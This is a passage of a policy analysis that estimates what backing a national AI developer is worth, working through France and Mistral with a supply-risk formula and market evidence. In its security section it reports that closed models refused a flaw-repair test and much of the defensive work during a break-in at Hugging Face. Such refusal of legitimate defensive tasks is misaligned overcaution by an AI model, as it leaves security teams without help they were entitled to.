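If the formula gives less than 0, the country chooses complete isolation, and if it gives more than 1, full openness. Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries should choose something in between, but that result depends on the inputs. With *α* at 0.5, *g* at 1 and *k* at 4, openness is 0.25 when the exposure cost (*λp*) is 1, and 0.75 when it is 0.5. The country should be fully open when *λp* is 0.4 and isolated when it is 2. Nobody has measured these quantities for any country, so the equation helps structure the argument for a mixed policy but provides no evidence for it.

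The paper's main empirical number is the cost of raising public money in India. A 1987 study estimated that each rupee of tax cost the Indian economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Singh and Sengupta divide this by an assumed *α* of 0.7 to get a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1, which each extra rupee of spending on sovereignty has to clear. But they measure sovereignty on an abstract scale, not in rupees. Before anyone could apply the threshold, the government would have to do the hardest part, which is deciding how much money a point of sovereignty is worth.

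Their practical advice is better than the threshold. They want India to spend as much on datasets as on computing, and to check that publicly funded chips are in use at least 75 per cent of the time, which a ministry could start measuring next month.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses system dynamics, a method that maps how quantities raise or lower one another over time. The model starts with a cabinet of AI servers, then adds cabinets up into data centres and data centres into a country's total computing power. More computing creates demand for more chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. If one of these runs short, growth slows until investment catches up, which can take years. A rival country can act on the same quantities to limit computing power, for example by blocking chips or attacking data centres.

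Clancy and Naugle propose two measures of sovereignty, each a share between 0 and 1. One is the computing power a country controls divided by all the computing power it uses. The other is the number of its own frontier models divided by all those it has access to. Such shares can mislead because they can rise when a country loses capacity. A country that owns one unit of computing power and rents three from abroad scores 0.25. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its score rises to 1, although it has lost three-quarters of its computing power. Clancy and Naugle also measure total AI power, which would fall in this case, so readers need both figures.

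Clancy and Naugle present the diagrams and growth curves in their paper as hypotheses. The data, which are in a supplement, come mostly from Epoch AI and include the chips, power and cost of 11 large data centres and the training time of recent models. When Clancy and Naugle checked their computing estimates against reported training times, the estimates were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the reported figures, which is accurate enough for rough planning.

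Other inputs in the paper are weaker. The paper assumes that five frontier models make a new generation of AI, a number it calls arbitrary. Its starting point for the compute needed to train a frontier model is the median of Epoch AI's "notable" models from 2025, about 4 × 10^24 operations. The largest model in the same data used more than 100 times as much, so a country that planned for the median would have far too little compute to train a frontier model.

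A government deciding whether to fund a developer can use the system model mainly to spot bottlenecks, since chips are of little use without the electricity to run them. Neither paper includes a term for what the country would use instead if it had no developer.

### How investors and customers reacted

Investors' trades also show what they think a developer is worth. Economists usually measure this with an event study, which compares how a company's share price moved after some news with how it would normally have moved that day.

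The best-known AI example followed DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5 per cent. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, its shares would have been expected to fall about 3 per cent, so the other 14 percentage points were probably a reaction to DeepSeek.

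Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips. Shares in Apple and Meta, which had more to gain than to lose from cheap AI, rose that day. But the market had barely reacted when DeepSeek released the model, and Nvidia's shares were at a record high again by the summer, as demand for chips kept growing. The episode shows that a follower can change expectations about a whole industry, and that those new expectations can be wrong. The fall in Nvidia's shares does not measure DeepSeek's value to China, because it is not a gain for the Chinese government.

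An event study of the June 2026 withdrawal would be much harder, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere were all privately held at the time. The nearest substitute for share prices is the valuations from funding rounds. ASML's investment in September 2025 valued Mistral at roughly €12 billion. In September 2026, three months after the withdrawal, Mistral's valuation was above €21 billion. Cohere's valuation rose from $7 billion in 2025 to $20.5 billion in October 2026.

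These increases fit the idea that the withdrawal made non-American developers more valuable, but they do not prove it. Cohere had announced its merger with Aleph Alpha two months before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI also grew extremely fast over the same year, so investors might have paid more for Mistral in any case. A fairer test would compare Mistral and Cohere with similar companies that do not market themselves as an alternative to American suppliers.

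There is even less evidence on customers. CEPA reported that European and Asian customers had started looking for other suppliers, though customers can look without switching. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but that could have many causes. The most informative evidence would be figures comparing foreign and American customers' spending before and after 12 June, which only Anthropic has.

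Canada later invested in Cohere. CNAS's latest data stop in June, so they cannot show whether other governments did the same. About half the projects CNAS has added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. Governments announced most of these before the order, so the trend towards local suppliers had other causes too.

### Downloads by origin

Downloads of open-weight models are easy to count, but the totals depend on what one includes. The Tony Blair Institute estimated that Chinese models had about twice the American share of new adoption in early 2026. In 2025, researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads over the previous year and American developers for 15.8 per cent. The remainder included models from individuals and groups with no clear nationality, who often publish altered versions of a company's model.

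Download counts are also a weak measure of use. An automated testing system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a ministry may download a model once and serve 50,000 staff with it. Small models get most of the downloads because they run on ordinary computers, so the totals are a poor guide to who supplies the strongest models. The counts also omit people who use DeepSeek through its free app, and Microsoft attributes much of DeepSeek's spread abroad to how accessible it is.

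Governments still mostly choose American models, which make up three-fifths of the foreign base models in CNAS's index. This is partly because national projects take a year or more, so many started when Llama was the obvious choice. Some governments may also be warier of Chinese weights than students or start-ups are. If the delay explains much of the American lead, the American share should fall as newer projects appear, and Qwen's gains in the index are an early sign of that.

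### The missing comparison

Almost all these methods measure how good a country's models are or how much AI activity it has, and leave out its next-best alternative.

Existing data sometimes allow a rough comparison. In Microsoft's table, China's entry, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, was 5.3 months behind the frontier, while France's best model was 7.0 months behind. Because anyone in France could download the DeepSeek model, France's developer added nothing in general capability to what the country could get free. The same was true of South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Microsoft accurately presented all five countries as members of a small group with frontier-level models, but each could download a better model than its own.

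Any value those developers had at the time had to come from something else, such as control, local knowledge or trained staff. A few analysts have begun to measure parts of this. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, rates 12 countries and blocs on how much control they have over everything in AI from minerals to models, and on how well they could keep it all running through a shock. The second rating comes closer to measuring the value of a fallback than any count of projects does.

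*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research group GovAI, measures how reliable the foreign alternative has been. It covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, compared with the United States. A long record of small delays is little help in estimating the chance of a sudden cut-off, and the data end just before the June order. Before that order, a European government could reasonably have read the figures as a sign that American supply was fairly dependable.

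The most direct way to measure a national model's importance is to compare it with an alternative on a single task. Apertus, the Swiss national model, is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is the right kind of evidence because the canton could have used Llama Scout instead. To complete the test, Ticino would have to adapt Llama Scout, or a stronger open model, on the same documents and with the same effort. If Apertus still translated better, the difference would be a fair measure of its value to Ticino's translators.

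## A worked assessment for France and Mistral

Ticino compared two models on one kind of document. A government deciding whether to back a developer needs the same comparison for everything the country does with AI, including in years when some of that AI is missing. A ministry could make it in seven steps:

1. List the functions that depend on AI, such as hospital records, software development and intelligence analysis, with a rough yearly benefit for each.
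2. List the ways access could fail, from the withdrawal of one model to the loss of all American services, with a length and a yearly chance for each.
3. For each failure, name what the country would use if it had no developer.
4. Check that the state could direct the developer during that failure, and that no other government could stop it.
5. Estimate how much more of the benefit the country would keep with the developer than without it.
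6. Subtract what the developer costs the state.
7. Repeat the sum with other assumptions, and note which ones change the answer.

The control check is easy to get wrong. For example, a ministry might count French companies' use of Mistral's models through Microsoft as protected, even though an American order could stop that use.

### A formula for supply

The supply part of the assessment fits on one line:

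*V* = *p* × *d* × *L* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂) − *C*

*V* is the developer's net value to the state each year. The table explains the other symbols and gives illustrative inputs for two cases. The €50 billion is a little under 2 per cent of French output, and nobody has measured the true figure.

| Symbol | Meaning | 18-day cut-off | Year-long cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Yearly chance of a cut-off | 100% | To be found |
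| *d* | Length of the cut-off in years | 0.049 | 1 |
| *L* | Yearly benefit at stake | €50 billion | €50 billion |
| *q*₁ | Share of the benefit kept with the national developer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *q*₂ | Share kept with the next-best alternative | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| *C* | Yearly cost to the state | €1 billion | €1 billion |

In the first case, the country loses access for 18 days every year. The developer saves 0.049 × €50 billion × 0.1, or about €0.25 billion, which leaves the state €0.75 billion a year worse off. With these inputs, supply alone never repays the cost, however likely the cut-off is. For it to do so, the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂ would have to exceed 0.4. In the June 2026 withdrawal, *q*₂ was close to 1 because other American models stayed available.

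In the second case, all American services stop for a year and developers elsewhere stop publishing new open-weight models. The national developer saves €50 billion × 0.5, or €25 billion, each time this happens. It repays its €1 billion a year if the chance of this happening in a given year exceeds 4 per cent (1 ÷ 25). A 4 per cent yearly chance amounts to about one chance in three over a decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

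The 4 per cent depends heavily on the low value of *q*₂. Downloaded models keep working after releases stop, so a country would keep only a fifth of the benefit if it had stored and tested nothing, had too few machines, or if progress that year were so fast that old models lost most of their value. Fast progress would also hurt the national developer, which would be training on whatever chips it already had, so 0.7 might then be too high.

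Changing one input at a time in the second case gives very different thresholds:

| Change to the year-long case | Yearly chance needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The state has stored and tested open-weight models (*q*₂ = 0.5) | 10% |
| The developer has too few chips to serve most users (*q*₁ = 0.3) | 20% |
| The cut-off lasts three months | 16% |
| The benefit at stake is €10 billion | 20% |
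| The benefit at stake is €100 billion | 2% |
| The developer costs the state €0.2 billion | 0.8% |

A ministry that foresees several kinds of failure should add up the expected saving for each and subtract *C* only once. If *q*₁ is less than *q*₂, it should count the difference as zero, because the country would use the alternative.

### Mistral's position in late 2026

Mistral's best model, Large 4, is much better than the company's earlier models. It scores 26 on the Intelligence Index, and Medium 3.5, the flagship until October, scores 5, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison page, *Mistral*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the same version of the index, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026).

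The preview of Large 4 had scored 38 on the previous version. After Artificial Analysis made 60 per cent of the tests private or kept their answers secret, the preview's score fell to 25, while Opus 5.5's did not change. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. A ministry that took *q*₁ from public tests would therefore have overestimated Mistral, but it would have overestimated the Chinese alternatives by a similar amount.

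Large 4 does best at programming. Three more weeks of training after the preview raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*; Nolan). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 40 per cent and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7 per cent for Large 4 and 19.3 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

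LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called high running costs the model's biggest fault at the preview. By late November, Artificial Analysis put the cost of one index task at $2.06, down from $4.21.

The assessment depends mainly on how Mistral's models compare with those France could download anyway. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) placed the preview first among models from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, six days after Mistral published Large 4. On general ability alone, *q*₁ − *q*₂ was therefore zero or less for as long as Chinese developers kept releasing weights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in October that the company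 would catch up with the American giants within a few months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The index scores give little support for that timeline.

Mistral's computing capacity may matter more than its Large 4 model. The company trained Large 4 in about two months on a cluster that draws only 10 megawatts (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). *Mistral AI’s €3B Series D Makes It Europe’s Sovereign AI Champion* (Park, 2026) reports that the company's larger site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has 13,800 newer Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power. It also reports plans for about 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027 and a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France before 2030.

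The plans will cost more than Mistral has raised. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion a gigawatt, 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion, more than twice the September funding round. Mistral is looking for others to share the cost. Besides its deal with Microsoft, it has introduced "European Compute Units", which pool customers' long-term commitments so that someone will build the capacity. It has also agreed a collaboration with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN that it values at hundreds of millions of euros. Mistral may use HUMAIN's data centres for customers in the region. France could not count on those machines in an emergency, because they would be under Saudi law.

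Mistral's revenue is growing from a low base. In April the company forecast that it would earn $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). That is $960 million a year, or about 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. It would cover little more than a third of the $2.6 billion a serious follower may need for research computing in the year to mid-2027. Investors will have to pay for most of the rest, and so far most of them have been private.

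Mistral's public customers include the French armed forces and the government of Luxembourg. Ang (2026) reports in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* that Singapore's defence ministry has worked with the company since 2024 and that the country's home-affairs science agency signed an agreement with it in 2025. The Singapore contracts are useful evidence because the government there has no patriotic reason to choose a French supplier and already adapts Chinese weights. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Ang that Chinese providers usually lack the tools or on-site engineers that companies need to deploy a model. She has an interest in making that claim, but it fits Mozilla's finding that organisations struggle more with running open models than with their quality.

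### The result for France

The next-best alternative to Mistral differs by function. For office work, French ministries could run a stored open model inside an assistant like the armed forces' GenIAl, and Mistral would add little. Software companies could rent Kimi K3.1 Pro from a French cloud host, but Mistral's machines and engineers would be valuable if every company in Europe tried to do that in the same week. Hospitals have fewer engineers than ministries or software companies, so they would gain most from a supplier that already knew their systems.

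Mistral could not serve everyone. The Bruyères-le-Châtel site could run about 1,150 copies of Large 4 at a dozen chips each. If each copy handled 100 requests at once, the site could handle 115,000. Microsoft estimates that roughly 20 million working-age people in France use AI. If one in 50 of them were waiting for an answer at the same moment on a busy morning, they would need more than three times that capacity, before counting customers abroad. So 0.7 is too high for *q*₁ in a long cut-off.

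The next table applies the formula to France with *L* still at €50 billion. The chances and shares are guesses, chosen to fit the evidence on models and machines.

| What fails | Yearly chance | Length | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company's newest models | 30% | 18 days | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |
| All American AI services | 3% | 3 months | 0.6 | 0.5 | €0.04 billion |
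| All American AI services and new open-weight models | 1% | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.3 | €0.10 billion |

On these guesses, the protection Mistral gives to France's supply is worth about €0.14 billion a year. That would justify a modest programme, but not one costing €1 billion a year. If the chance of the worst failure were 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the value would rise to about €0.54 billion, still below €1 billion.

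France does not publish what Mistral costs it, and *C* may be quite low. Money that the armed forces pay Mistral is a cost only where another supplier would have done the same job for less. Bpifrance's shares are an investment that the state may sell at a profit. But the state has to help protect the company from foreign intelligence services, and Mistral asks for much more in its policy playbook, including a European fund of €100 million a year for doctorates shared with companies and a €500 million scheme of grants and tax credits. Other companies would benefit from both, and other countries would share the cost, so only part of this money counts toward *C* for France.

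The government should also ask which spending made a difference. Samsung, ASML and American venture funds would probably have kept Mistral going without Bpifrance. If so, the French state would have had most of the €0.14 billion anyway, and should count only what its own money added, such as chips reserved for hospitals.

The largest cost could be the benefit lost by steering users to a weaker model, which would not appear in any budget. *Mistral AI is Europe’s Last Chance*, an essay urging Europe to unite behind the company, calls on the EU to require governments to choose a European provider and to encourage companies to do the same. If such a rule moved a tenth of French AI use to a model that delivered 90 per cent of the benefit, France would lose €0.5 billion a year (50 × 0.1 × 0.1), more than three times the expected saving.

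The essay also calls for a 5-gigawatt data centre by 2030. At Epoch AI's price, this would cost about $190 billion (€163 billion), or €16 billion a year over ten years. If taxpayers paid it all, the developer would repay its cost in the year-long case only if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded 65 per cent. But customers would pay for much of it, and the essay's main argument is about income rather than supply. It predicts that a few AI companies will take over a growing share of office work, and warns that all the profits and taxes could go abroad. A government that accepts this forecast can subtract the extra tax and dividends it expects from *C*. It should then explain why it expects Mistral, which has 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, to be one of those companies.

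### Security, standards and bargaining

Mistral may also benefit France in years when nothing is cut off. The formula leaves out these benefits, and a ministry would do better to judge them separately than to invent prices for them.

**Security** is probably the most valuable of the three for France. Mistral can train models on secret data using engineers the state can vet, although France's defence AI agency could do some of that work.

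Large 4 will also do defensive tasks that closed models refuse. On a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, Mistral reports a score of 82 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the defenders first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from Z.ai, according to Nolan. So a cyber-defence team needs an open-weight model, but not necessarily a French one, since Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51 per cent, below two Chinese open models at 56 and 57.

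The benefit is hard to price because it comes mainly from avoiding rare disasters. Its size depends on what an enemy can do, and the armed forces keep the best evidence secret.

Mistral's influence on standards may have helped or hurt France. The company helped persuade the French government to seek lighter rules in the AI Act, and people who disagree about those rules will disagree about whether France gained. Nobody can observe the law that the EU would have passed without Mistral. A cautious ministry would leave this effect out of its assessment.

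A credible alternative can help France bargain for better terms from American suppliers, but the gain is small while good open-weight models are available. It would come in years without a cut-off, so a ministry can add it to the losses avoided during cut-offs without double counting. This gain is hard to measure because suppliers keep their contracts confidential and France cannot see the price it would have paid without Mistral.

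Ministers can use the supply figure to test these judgements. If Mistral cost the state €1 billion a year and saved €0.14 billion, they would have to believe that the three effects together were worth at least €0.86 billion a year. If it cost €0.2 billion, that threshold would fall to €0.06 billion, a tiny fraction of what France spends on defence. There is therefore a fairly good case for modest support, but spending several times as much would have to be justified almost entirely by security or future profits.

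### Which inputs could be measured

The result depends most on the chance of a long cut-off and on the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₂. The chance cannot be measured. No ally has faced a general cut-off of American AI services in the four years or so since ChatGPT appeared. But a country that faced a 50 per cent chance every year would still get through four years unharmed about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), so the record rules out very little. Ministers can at least compare their own estimates with the threshold. Two people who put the yearly chance at 1 per cent and 3 per cent can agree that a developer with a 10 per cent threshold is not worth its cost on supply grounds.

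The shares are much easier to measure, and France could start with a drill in which a hospital group and a tax office each switch off American AI for a week. Half the staff would use Mistral's service, and the other half would use a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that a French contractor runs. Managers would record how much work each group finished and how much of it someone had to redo, which would directly measure the advantage of Mistral's engineers and tools. Because the drill would not measure what happens when the whole country needs the same machines, the government would also need to list the chips in France, who controls them and how many users they could serve.

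The state can work out most of *C* from its own accounts, and could find the price premium by inviting other companies to bid for the same work with open-weight models. The benefit at stake is harder to estimate. What people pay for AI is a lower limit, because they would not buy it if it were worth less to them. Surveys of hours saved give a higher figure, but people may overestimate how much time they save, and some would use that time for less valuable work.

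### A country with no developer yet

A country starting from nothing would pay for years before it had any protection. Suppose it spends €1 billion a year for ten years, gets a useful model after three, and otherwise matches the year-long case. It pays €10 billion for seven years of protection, so the yearly chance of a cut-off has to exceed 5.7 per cent (10 ÷ (7 × 25)) rather than 4 per cent.

The project might also fail. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success and the government pays for all ten years regardless, the threshold doubles to 11.4 per cent. If the government stops funding a failed project after three years, the expected cost falls to €6.5 billion and the threshold to 7.4 per cent. A firm date for stopping a failed project therefore lowers the threshold considerably, provided ministers keep to it.

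Belgium would also have a better alternative than France has, because Mistral already exists. It could download Large 4 or buy Mistral's service. If that raised *q*₂ from 0.2 to 0.5, the 7.4 per cent would become 18.6. Belgium would first have to read the licence, since Mistral publishes Large 4 under its own terms, and would need an agreement on whom Mistral would serve in a shortage. Luxembourg has gone further and invested in Mistral, which lists it among the new investors in its September round. The investment gives Luxembourg a small share of any profits as well as a supplier.

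Most such countries should spend first on stored models, machines to run them on and engineers who have practised running them. They would need the machines and many of the engineers for a national model, so little of the spending would be wasted if they later decided to train one. Japan has a better case than Belgium for starting to train one now, because it could not expect Mistral to put Japanese customers ahead of European ones in a worldwide shortage, and because its industrial companies are willing to pay part of the cost.
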